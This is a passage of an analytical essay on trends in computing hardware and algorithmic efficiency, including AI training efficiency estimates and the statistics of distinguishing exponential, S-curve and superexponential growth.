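If a method's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency can rise exponentially after a single discovery. Suppose the advantage is proportional to C^0.3, close to the exponents above. The compute used for notable AI models has grown about 4.1 times a year, so the advantage grows by a factor of

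4.1^0.3 = 1.53

each year. The table follows the advantage from the year of the discovery.

| Years since the discovery | Compute | Advantage over the old method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 69 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 4,750 | 12.7 |

The advantage doubles about every 20 months, even though there have been no new discoveries since year zero. If compute only doubled each year, the advantage would grow by 23% a year, and if compute stopped growing, so would the advantage. Effective compute grows at the product of the growth rates of compute and the advantage, which is 4.1 × 1.53, or 6.3 times a year, and all of that growth comes from using more compute.

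Developers do benefit, since an LSTM would cost them far more at today's scale than in 2017. But the curve is smooth because spending rose steadily and chips improved, not because new ideas arrived steadily, so it does not show that researchers will keep finding better methods at the same rate.

This effect disappears if the target stays fixed. At any one level of loss, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer reduces the compute needed by a fixed factor, and after the switch, that compute falls further only if something else improves. Hernandez and Brown's fixed target therefore avoids the problem. An equation fitted to many models might avoid it too, as one commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out, because developers train models of different sizes in the same year. If newer models were no better than older ones with the same compute, the equation should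 show no progress. In practice, though, newer models have used more compute so consistently that it is hard to separate the effect of compute from that of release date.

The measured rate of progress depends on the reference method as much as on the target. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency grows exponentially relative to an LSTM, by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so their growth rate relative to that Transformer is zero.

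### How far the experiments can be extended

The experiments used tiny models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM had 20.5 million. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per piece of text, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 operations. The estimate for 2023 assumes the same curve holds at about 130,000 times as much compute.

Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents cause large errors in the estimated gain. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the loss at 10^16 operations fixed. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or about 1.8 to 2.6 times a year. When they instead held the curves' coefficients fixed, it ranged from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold, although this also changes the losses that the curves give within the range of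 the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case.

The LSTM results are also less certain than the Transformer results. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has made the same effort for LSTMs. With better settings, the LSTM might have scaled better in these experiments, which would shrink the Transformer's advantage. The Transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within another team's range of 0.092 to 0.106, but Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different data.

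The estimate for Chinchilla scaling also depends on developers having followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows how the developer chose the size.

Even so, the experiments are strong evidence that the advantage of Transformers grew within the range tested, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the total efficiency gain by 2023.

### Counting the same gain twice

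In February 2026, Steven Byrnes heavily revised *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, his critique of the faster estimates. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, bases much of his argument on work by Gundlach and colleagues. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer itself and the correction of Kaplan's rule, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% a year. This allows for a factor of up to 3 from mixture-of-experts models, 1.5 from the small components, and 2 from improvements that the experiments left out. He treats methods for handling longer texts as a separate, important gain that he cannot quantify.

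One claim Byrnes questioned was a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that efficiency improvements were worth about a 4-fold gain a year. Amodei described "compute multipliers" that his field regularly discovers, most of them around 1.2, some around 2 and a few around 10. Byrnes took this to imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years and suspected that the estimate counted some improvements twice.

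Shorter number formats, for example, can count as both hardware and algorithmic progress. Suppose a company buys chips that can calculate with shorter numbers, and its programmers then adapt the training program so that using them does little harm. The cost falls by a factor of 1.3. The programmers can fairly claim the gain, but the chip's specifications already include the higher speed, so multiplying hardware progress by algorithmic progress would count the 1.3 twice.

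Byrnes's example of the company that buys more chips, described earlier, involves the same double counting. One commenter listed the share of theoretical speed that large training runs achieved, which was 30% in a 2019 example, 46% in 2022, and between 38% and 55% in examples from 2024 and 2025. Reaching these figures took considerable work, but most of it offset the difficulties of larger systems. The gains from such work are also limited, because no program can use more than 100% of a chip's speed. Byrnes therefore argues that it cannot produce exponential improvement indefinitely.

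Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, suggests a way to keep the accounts separate. Lu defines compute as the work that a plain version of the model would need, with every part active and all numbers in the same format. Efficiency is then the amount of this work done per unit of energy, which Lu splits roughly into

efficiency ≈ silicon × number format × architecture × systems

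Each improvement should be counted under only one factor. For example, the gain from using shorter numbers counts under number format, whether chip designers or programmers made it possible. But Lu concedes that the factors affect one another, so the division is approximate.

### The cost of matching GPT-2

Two attempts to explain the falling cost of matching GPT-2 show how much the share credited to each cause can vary. Byrnes breaks down the 600-fold fall between 2019 and 2026. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examines an earlier replication by Andrej Karpathy, who matched the model for $672 in 2024. The table uses Gundlach's upper estimate of $50,000 for the original cost.

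| Source of the saving | Byrnes, 2019 to 2026 | Gundlach, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 10 |
| Better data and better use of data | 8 | 3 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Not estimated |
| Fitting the program to the machine | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 600 | 74 |

Gundlach's hardware factor is larger than Byrnes's, even though it covers two fewer years, because he compared the hourly rental prices of the chips, while Byrnes assumed an improvement of 30% a year. At that rate, Gundlach's five years would give a hardware factor of only 3.7. His last factor, which is whatever the others leave unexplained, would then rise from 2.5 to 6.7. He warns that his inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

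Data may also matter more in this comparison than in others. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while Karpathy used a collection of educational web pages. Educational text is especially suitable for the tests of knowledge or reasoning on which both replications had to match GPT-2. OpenAI also passed the same text through the model many times, which is less efficient than using new text, so Gundlach attributes part of the saving to better use of data rather than better data. He guesses that better data quality alone, with the amount of text held fixed, contributed a factor of 2 to 4.

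### A public race to train a small model

In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that began in 2024, programmers compete to train a small model of GPT-2's type as quickly as possible. Every entry must reach the same loss on the same text, using eight H100 chips and a model of roughly the same size. Every record comes with its code and training results, so the contest avoids many of the gaps in company data.

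Gundlach estimated that the number of operations needed fell about 30-fold, which accounts for nearly all the time saved. Running the operations faster contributed only a factor of 1.1, so counting the same gain under both hardware and software is a minor problem here. However, he used AI models to estimate the operation counts, and the starting program was already well adapted to its chips.

The contest's rate of progress depends on the starting date. Gundlach counted from 2019, because the first program resembled GPT-2, which came out that year. Spread over seven years, the gain was 1.6 times a year. But contestants achieved the whole gain in about two years, and over that period the rate would be more than 5 times a year. The longer period makes sense if they were partly adding improvements that others had discovered since 2019. Some of their tricks may also work only for this contest,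 and its founder has said that certain ones are unlikely to help larger models.

The result of 1.6 times a year is almost the same as the rate Gundlach's team estimated for models of this size between 2012 and 2023. But the earlier rate includes the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the contest does not, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. For 2019 to 2023, which both cover, the team's paper implies a 2.9-fold gain, while the contest's average rate implies a 6.8-fold gain. Gundlach thinks part of the difference comes from tricks specific to the contest, but also that the paper probably missed some improvements.

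### The case for faster progress

Anson Ho accepts much of the argument about scale but still thinks progress is fast. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, he gave a best guess that software becomes about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The estimate covers better data and post-training as well as algorithms. Several methods with different weaknesses all point to gains of several times a year, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2 to 5 times a year.

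Ho also notes that AI models improved over the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent algorithms cannot explain this, because their advantage grows only with compute. He thinks better data is the more likely cause. Developers now filter and rewrite their training text, generate new text with other models, and spend billions of dollars on data-related work.

But Ho finds his own estimate hard to explain. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have broadly similar designs. He doubts that better data and scale-dependent algorithms fully account for such a gain.

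Other defenders of fast progress argue that the experiments left out too much. One commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimated that one of them, a newer optimizer called Muon, doubles efficiency by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that they had deliberately stopped at 2023, when the period covered by the 2024 study ends, so the experiments don't show whether progress sped up afterwards. Commenters also noted that Amodei's figure of 4 times a year was a guess about the current rate, not an average since 2018. They suggested the rate could have risen because many more researchers now work on the problem.

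The same commenter saw evidence of unpublished algorithms in Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matched two families of 2023 models on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because both the data and the methods differed. To separate their effects, researchers would have to train old and new methods on old and new data, at sizes far beyond those that Gundlach and colleagues could afford.

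## Why might hardware and software grow at steady, similar rates?

Engineers, economists and futurists have proposed several reasons why computing should improve by a steady percentage each year. Most of their theories concern hardware. The theories differ on what should happen if, for example, research budgets stop growing, the market stops expanding or chips stop getting faster.

### Tools that build better tools

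Engineers use computers to design the next generation of computers, so better computers may speed up the development of even better ones. In 2005, Kurzweil included this feedback in the equations described earlier.

Those equations give exponential growth only because they make computing power exactly proportional to knowledge, and the speed at which knowledge grows exactly proportional to computing power. More generally, knowledge W might grow according to

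dW/dt = kW^a

If a = 1, growth is exponential. If a = 0.5, W eventually grows as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. If a = 2, W becomes infinite in a finite time. Feedback therefore produces steady growth only if a is exactly 1, and Kurzweil's argument includes no reason to expect that value.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil showed that any a above 1 leads to infinite knowledge in finite time. He considered his assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge conservative, because independent innovations, such as a better circuit and a faster algorithm, multiply each other's effects. But if every equal addition to knowledge multiplied computing power by the same factor, knowledge would again become infinite in finite time. He rejected that outcome because matter and energy are finite and because past trends matched a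 double exponential. Since he used those trends to choose the equation, they are not independent evidence for it.

The theory can be tested, because it implies that doubling times should keep shrinking. By Kurzweil's estimate, the doubling time of computing power shrank from three years at the start of the twentieth century to two years around 1950 and one year by 2005. But the performance per dollar of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 doubled about every two and a half years.

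### Forecasts that become targets

A forecast can come true because people work to meet it. Denning and Lewis (2017), in *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth*, call this the standard explanation of Moore's law. Chip companies expected density to double on schedule and designed their chips to meet that schedule, since a company that fell behind would lose customers. An industry road map also helps equipment makers and chip designers prepare for the same generation of chips at the same time.

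Such a target is a ratio. To fit twice as many components into the same area, designers reduce each one's length and width to √(1/2), or about 71%, of their previous values. Repeating that reduction at regular intervals produces exponential growth in the number of components per unit area.

Expectations did affect the timing. Moore recalled that companies moved from a three-year to a two-year cycle to get ahead of competitors. But setting a target doesn't make an improvement possible. Chip makers also wanted higher clock speeds, yet clock speeds levelled off. Denning and Lewis add that other industries can't achieve such growth just by wanting it, because no known technology would let a car travel 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol. A road map may explain the timing of improvements, but not why further improvements remain possible. It also doesn't explain why algorithms would improve at a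 similar rate, since their developers follow no such plan.

### Growth in chips, systems and markets

Denning and Lewis argue more broadly that exponential growth has to occur in chips, complete computer systems and the community of users at the same time. A stall in any one of them would hold back the others. Chips have an unusual advantage because they consist of huge numbers of simple, nearly identical parts that engineers can shrink together.

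Complete systems improve only if programs can use the additional hardware. Suppose a fraction p of a program's running time on one processor goes to steps that must happen in sequence. According to Amdahl's law, n processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / (p + (1 − p)/n)

With p = 10%, even a thousand processors make the program only 9.9 times as fast. But people with more processors often process more data. If every processor handles its own share of the data, the work done in a given time grows by a factor of p + (1 − p)n (Gustafson's law), which is about 900 in the same example. Adding processors can therefore keep increasing a system's output if users have enough data to process.

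Users also have to pay for the growth. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law, so each new generation of chips needs a larger market. Of the 25 companies that made the most advanced chips around 2000, only three were still making the necessary investments by the late 2010s.

When one technology reaches its limits, companies can switch to another, as they did when they moved from raising clock speeds to adding cores. Denning and Lewis cite Kurzweil's chart of five successive computing technologies, which shows speed rising by 14 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2000. They give the doubling time as 1.3 years, but 14 orders of magnitude in a century is a doubling every 2.15 years. Such switches produce steady growth only if each new technology is ready when the old one stalls and has enough room for improvement.

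Denning and Lewis argue that the number of users grows exponentially at first because each user persuades others at a constant rate until the market fills up. They then conclude that Moore's law is exponential because its rate of change is proportional to its current state, but this only restates the definition of exponential growth without giving a cause. Their account is more convincing as a list of conditions that growth needs than as an explanation of why growth is steady.

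### How Wright's law produces Moore's law

Costs may fall because manufacturers gain experience, not simply because time passes. In 1936, Theodore Paul Wright published a study of the cost of making airplanes. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), he attributed falling labor costs to workers' growing experience and better tools. Wright's law generalizes the pattern to

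c = a·Q^(−w)

where c is the cost of one unit, Q is the total number of units made so far, and a and w are constants. Each doubling of Q multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

The formula does not mention time. But suppose cumulative production grows exponentially, so that Q = Q₀·e^(rt). Substituting this into Wright's law gives

c = a·(Q₀·e^(rt))^(−w) = a·Q₀^(−w)·e^(−wrt)

Since a·Q₀^(−w) is constant, the cost falls exponentially at the rate wr, which is Moore's law in its loose sense.

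The exponential fall in costs depends on production continuing to grow. The table assumes that each doubling of cumulative production cuts costs by 20%. In one case, cumulative production doubles every year. In the other, the factory makes the same number of units every year.

| Year | Total made, doubling yearly | Cost | Total made, constant output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
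| 1 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| 3 | 8 | 51 | 4 | 64 |
| 7 | 128 | 21 | 8 | 51 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 3.5 | 16 | 41 |

The manufacturer learns equally well from each doubling of cumulative output, whether output is constant or growing exponentially. But when output is constant, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so costs no longer fall exponentially over time.

If μ is the rate at which costs fall, the derivation implies w = μ/r, which is known as Sahal's identity. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms it in data on many technologies and finds that Wright's and Moore's laws have similar explanatory power. This is partly because, when yearly output grows exponentially with some ups and downs, cumulative production also grows exponentially but with smaller ups and downs, so its logarithm rises almost linearly with time.

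This makes it hard to show that experience lowers costs. If costs fell for an unrelated reason while production happened to grow exponentially, dividing one rate by the other would still give a value for w. Lower prices can also increase production, because more people buy the product. The two laws make clearly different predictions only when the growth rate of production changes. Anyone who forecasts with Wright's law also has to predict production first.

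Experience does not always reduce costs. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) covers American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The cost of building a plant fell from 1902 to 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then levelled off. Wright's law cannot account for the rise, because it predicts that costs fall as cumulative production grows, and cumulative production never falls.

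Coal plants also ran into physical limits. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the coal's energy into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold over 80 years, then stayed at 32% to 34% for about half a century. Current designs typically have a theoretical limit of around 46%. The price of coal fluctuated without a long-term trend, so fuel limited how far the cost of electricity could fall, however cheap the plants became.

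### Eighteen times as much research

Chip makers also increased their research enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an equation common in economic models of growth:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If research productivity is constant, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. To test whether it is constant for chips, Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers. They divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree to estimate how many researchers the companies could hire. The estimated number of researchers rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 7% a year. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a processor kept doubling roughly every two years, so research productivity fell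 18-fold.

If productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would have risen 18-fold. A two-year doubling corresponds to a continuous growth rate of 0.35 a year. At 18 times that rate, the number of transistors would have been doubling every six weeks by 2014.

The size of the increase in research effort depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues found an 8-fold rise when they weighted each company's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, and a 26-fold rise when they used a broader count. Intel's effort rose 347-fold, but that figure is a poor guide to the industry because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the spending in 1971.

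Bloom and colleagues assumed a constant growth rate for transistors instead of measuring it each year. Processors improved unevenly, but a slowdown in later years would mean that research productivity fell even further. Some researchers may also duplicate each other's work. If effective effort rises only as the 0.75 power of the number of researchers, 18 times as many researchers provide about 9 times as much effort. Growth did not rise to match even this smaller increase. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the 2020 journal version.

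Growth that needs more researchers every year does not sustain itself. To see the difference, let A be the number of transistors on a chip and S the research effort, and suppose that research gets harder as A rises:

(dA/dt)/A = c·S·A^(−β)

For A to grow at a constant rate g, S must grow at the rate βg. The 18-fold increase over 43 years gives βg = 0.067, and with g = 0.35, β is about 0.19. If S then stopped growing, solving the equation shows that t years later the growth rate would be

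g / (1 + βgt) = 0.35 / (1 + 0.067t)

The doubling time would lengthen from two years to four after 15 years and to six after 30. In Kurzweil's feedback, a is about 0.8 instead of 1, which is too weak to sustain exponential growth without more researchers.

Cheaper and better chips attract more customers, and chip makers could still use the added revenue to pay for the researchers. This cycle might keep growth steady for decades. But research effort cannot grow by 7% a year forever unless the number of people able to do the research grows as fast.

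### Hanson's puzzle

None of these theories explains why algorithms should improve about as fast as hardware. In 2013, Robin Hanson pointed out that huge companies develop hardware through coordinated internal research, while many small groups develop algorithms, mostly for their own problems, and copy from each other. Despite this difference, he estimated that the two growth rates were well within a factor of two of each other.

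Even growth rates that close can lead to very different totals. Hanson's examples included sparse linear systems, which are large sets of equations with mostly zero coefficients, and the N-body problem of calculating how a group of objects, such as stars, move under each other's gravity.

| Problem | Period | Gain from hardware | Gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse linear systems | 25 years | 10,000-fold (45% a year) | 1 million-fold (74% a year) |
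| N-body problem | 30 years | 10 million-fold (71% a year) | 10 billion-fold (115% a year) |

In both examples, the continuous growth rate for algorithms is about one and a half times that for hardware. But the total gain from algorithms is 100 times the gain from hardware in the first example and 1,000 times in the second.

Hanson took his examples from Grace's work, and some came from people who had chosen impressive cases. Sherry and Thompson later surveyed algorithm families and found that most improved more slowly than hardware, so there is less coincidence to explain than Hanson thought.

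Hanson considered several common causes. Both technologies are digital, which makes formal reasoning easier, but plenty of digital technologies improve more slowly. Experts in both fields use software tools but do not usually give them much of the credit. Better algorithms might drive hardware progress, but that did not match what he had heard. He preferred the opposite explanation, that faster computers lead to better algorithms by letting researchers try more of the many ideas they always have. He later added that researchers might already know better methods that become worthwhile only on larger machines.

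A third link between hardware and algorithms requires no new ideas at all. Suppose an old method needs work proportional to n^p and a new one n^q, where n is the size of the problem and p is larger than q. Suppose also that people always choose the largest problem they can finish with the new method. If computers have speed H, then n is proportional to H^(1/q). The advantage of the new method, n^(p−q), is therefore proportional to

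H^(p/q − 1)

If the new method reduces the work from n² to n, its advantage grows as fast as hardware speed. If it reduces the work from n³ to n², the advantage grows at half that rate. This could make the two rates similar wherever people measure algorithms on ever larger problems. Similarly, Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's measured advantage grew with training compute. This effect cannot explain gains on a fixed problem, such as Grötschel's linear program.

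### Did algorithms slow down when hardware did?

Hanson's preferred explanation implies that algorithms should improve more slowly when hardware does. By 2013, individual processors were getting faster slowly, while parallel hardware, which carries out many steps at once, was still improving quickly. He therefore expected progress to slow for serial algorithms, which carry out one step at a time, and to continue for parallel ones.

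Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that since the 1980s, more problems have had parallel improvements than serial ones. That fits the direction of Hanson's prediction but not its timing. According to Li, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*, progress in exact serial algorithms peaked in the 1970s and progress in parallel algorithms in the 1980s. Clock speeds did not level off until about 2002, so progress in serial algorithms slowed decades too early to fit the prediction, and progress in parallel algorithms peaked before multicore chips became common.

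A shortage of possible improvements explains the early slowdown better. Li and colleagues cite research showing that for about half the problems studied, the work the best algorithm must do already grows as slowly with problem size as is mathematically possible. Faster computers cannot help researchers find a better growth rate for those problems.

Approximation algorithms, which save time by allowing a limited error, have followed a different pattern. Li and colleagues surveyed 118 problems and found that about 8% to 12% of them gained from such algorithms in each decade since the 1970s. The share stayed in that range even though processor speeds rose rapidly during part of this period and then stalled.

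However, these surveys count theoretical improvements, which researchers can often find with pencil and paper. Faster hardware should matter more for programs that developers improve by trial and error, such as the solvers described earlier. Progress in linear programming slowed around 2004, soon after clock speeds levelled off, which fits Hanson's explanation. But mixed-integer solvers ran on the same computers and kept improving quickly for years afterwards, so slower hardware progress cannot fully explain the slowdown in linear programming.

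AI provides more direct evidence about how much computing power researchers need. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pre-training improvements used in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. But among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

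Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This counts against the idea that most new algorithms must wait for larger machines. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's claim that faster computers let researchers try more ideas, because limiting the compute each project can use is different from a hardware slowdown that reduces how many projects researchers can run.

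A proper test would follow one field for several decades and track the computing power available to algorithm researchers, the number of researchers, and the gains on a fixed set of problems. Bloom and colleagues could separate effort from productivity for chips because companies report their research spending. The surveys of algorithms have no comparable record of effort, so a slowdown in their data could be due to slower computers, fewer researchers or harder problems.

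## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve or from faster growth?

Some theories of why computing improves imply that its percentage growth will slow, and others that it will speed up. Hardware records of a century or more are long enough to rule out a single constant growth rate, but a decade of data usually fits slowing, steady and accelerating curves about equally well.

### An S-curve before it bends

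The standard S-curve, the logistic, is the solution of

dx/dt = g·x·(1 − x/K)

where x is the current value, K is the ceiling and g is the growth rate far below the ceiling. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, g(1 − x/K). At 10% of the ceiling, growth has slowed by only a tenth. At half the ceiling, called the midpoint or inflection point, it has slowed by half.

Suppose some measure of hardware starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 320. Without the ceiling, it would double every two years. An analyst who doesn't know about the ceiling records the measure every two years for ten years and fits an exponential to the data.

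| Year | True value | Share of ceiling | Exponential fitted to years 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1% | 3.9 |
| 8 | 15.3 | 5% | 15.2 |
| 10 | 29.2 | 9% | 29.8 |
| 12 | 53.5 | 17% | 58.5 |
| 16 | 142 | 45% | 226 |
| 20 | 244 | 76% | 874 |

The fitted curve doubles every 2.05 years and stays within about 2% of the true values for the first ten years, but its forecast for year 20 is 3.6 times too high.

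Real measurements are much less accurate than 2%. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for AI chips, for example, lie up to 30% away from the fitted line. Suppose the measurements in the table have independent random errors of 10%. A simple test for bending is to fit a parabola to the logarithms and check whether its curvature differs from zero. Over the first ten years, the true curvature is only a third of the standard error of the estimate. In nearly four out of ten such series, the fitted curve would bend upward, so slowing growth would look like accelerating growth. Detecting the slowdown at two standard errors would take measurements accurate to about 1.6%. By year 16, when the quantity is at 45% of its ceiling, the slowdown is detectable even with 10% errors, because the curvature is 2.7 standard errors from zero.

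Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem by splitting the equation into a growth term and a damping term, here 1 − x/K. Early data contain a lot of information about growth but almost none about damping, which has hardly begun. If the curve is exactly logistic and the measurements are perfect, three values are enough to calculate the ceiling. But a real slowdown may not be logistic. The damping term could equal 1 until x reaches half the ceiling, and then start to fall. Growth would be exactly exponential up to that point, and even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then would contain no information about the ceiling.

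### S-curves that predict the end too early

People who fit S-curves to unfinished growth tend to make the opposite mistake from the analyst in the example. Sandberg and colleagues found that the estimated midpoint is usually close to the date of the forecast. In their simulated epidemic, the estimate kept moving forward with the forecast date until the real midpoint arrived. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so such a forecast amounts to guessing that the final level will be about twice the present one.

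Sandberg and colleagues (2021) give two real cases in which forecasters predicted a peak too early. In 1956, M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Forecasters have announced an imminent peak many times since, and production was still rising in 2021. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October after about 14 million infections worldwide. A little over a year later, there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the curve's midpoint as a lower bound on the true ceiling, at least when damping grows steadily with size.

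Their main remedy is to know something about the mechanism. To test this, they took five noisy measurements from before the midpoint of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it. But the experiment is weak support for the remedy, because they had assumed beforehand that every ceiling between 0 and 2 was equally likely. The average of that range is 1, so the estimates would have been close to the truth even if the measurements had been useless.

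### Why a straight line and a high R² prove little

Analysts often support an exponential with R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses from the line) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

When a series grows several hundredfold, its logarithms spread widely around their average. This makes the second sum very large, so almost any rising line gives a high R². In the example, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the true values, measured every two years from year 0 to year 20, has an R² of 0.98. Yet by year 20 the doubling time has lengthened from two years to more than eight.

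METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of software tasks that an AI system completes half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. It reported that this length grows exponentially, also with an R² of 0.98. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and put the midpoint at June 6, 2025. The newest model in their data came out that November, so the midpoint is close to the end of the data, where the bias Sandberg and colleagues describe would put it.

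Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured these errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted its line to the logarithm of task length. In minutes, a 10% error on a 150-minute value adds 14 times as much squared error as a 100% error on a 4-minute value, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the few newest models. Ge and colleagues concede that the two errors are not directly comparable, and claim only that a plateau fits the data about as well as continued growth. METR's chart has since gained more models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recomputes it with data up to May 2026 and does not dispute its exponential trend.

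Standard formulas for a trend line's confidence intervals assume independent errors, so the intervals are too narrow when errors persist from year to year. If one good chip design keeps performance above the trend for three years, those three values amount to little more than one piece of evidence. Twenty yearly values with a correlation of 0.7 between neighbours give about as much information about the average level as three or four independent ones. In the extreme case, a random walk with drift, shocks never fade.

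Many charts also show only record-setters, such as the fastest computer or densest chip to date. Historians can find the best machine of 1950 more easily than a fair sample of all machines, but a series of records can't fall. Among 100 random numbers with no trend, about five on average will exceed everything before them, and a chart of those five would rise at every point.

### Better tests

A fairer comparison fits several curves to the same data and penalizes the more flexible ones, since a curve with more adjustable parameters will always fit at least as well as a simpler version of itself. One common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

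BIC = p·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. Lower scores are better. With 30 data points, an extra parameter improves the score only if it makes the data at least 5.5 times as probable. The Akaike criterion (AIC) replaces ln(n) with 2, a smaller penalty for any series longer than seven points.

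Economists also test for a change in slope. They fit one line to the logarithms before a date and another after it, then check whether the two lines fit better than a single line by more than chance would explain. Trying every possible date makes it more likely that a break will appear by chance, so the test needs a stricter threshold when they use the data to choose the date.

The most direct test is to hide the latest data, fit the curves to the rest and see which predicts the hidden values best. In the worked example, the exponential fitted to the first ten years is about 10% too high in year 12, 26% in year 14 and 59% in year 16. If measurement errors were 10%, the miss in year 12 could not be told apart from noise, but the miss in year 16 would be clear. So hidden data can separate the curves only if they include the bend. Even then, some models predict about equally well. *Statistical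 Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Moore's and Wright's laws and found them nearly tied.

### Six series in which growth sped up

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), by Béla Nagy and three colleagues, tested whether six long series grew at a constant rate. The series cover data storage, data transmission and speed of calculation, each measured by performance and by performance per dollar or a similar cost. Five of the six start in the nineteenth century, with punched cards, early cables and mechanical calculators. Christopher Magee and Heebyung Koh had collected the data for a 2006 paper, and Nagy's team used only the points that set a new record.

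They fitted a curve with an adjustable bend, λ:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential with growth rate β. If λ is positive, growth slows. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year, 0.693 times the size of λ. With λ = −0.1, each year's doubling time would be about 25 days shorter than the last. The researchers also allowed errors close together in time to be correlated, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of a simple fitted line.

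In all six series, λ was negative and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero. Every series was therefore inconsistent with a constant exponential but consistent with superexponential growth. But a negative λ implies infinite performance at a finite date, which is impossible, so the formula must eventually fail. The estimates of that date were also far too uncertain to be useful.

The researchers then tried two alternatives. Kurzweil's double exponential did worse than the first curve on BIC in four of the six series. A pair of ordinary exponentials, joined at a date chosen by the computer, did better than the first curve in five of the six, although the differences were too small to settle the matter. The joined exponentials imply a quite different future, because their growth rate is constant after the break. All the curves stay close together where there are data and diverge widely afterwards.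 So the study is good evidence that growth was faster in the late twentieth century than in the nineteenth, but weak evidence that it was still accelerating when the data end.

### A break around 1944

The economist William Nordhaus found a break of this kind in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), which compiled the price and speed of computing from hand calculation and the abacus to the personal computers of 2006. Over that time, the cost of a given amount of calculation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion, an average of one halving every 3.7 years over the 156 years from 1850. Only one decade after the war was close to that average, as the table shows. The table converts his logarithmic rates to ordinary percentages.

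| Period | Yearly fall in price | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | 115 years |
| 1945 to 1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955 to 1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965 to 1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975 to 1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985 to 1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995 to 2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

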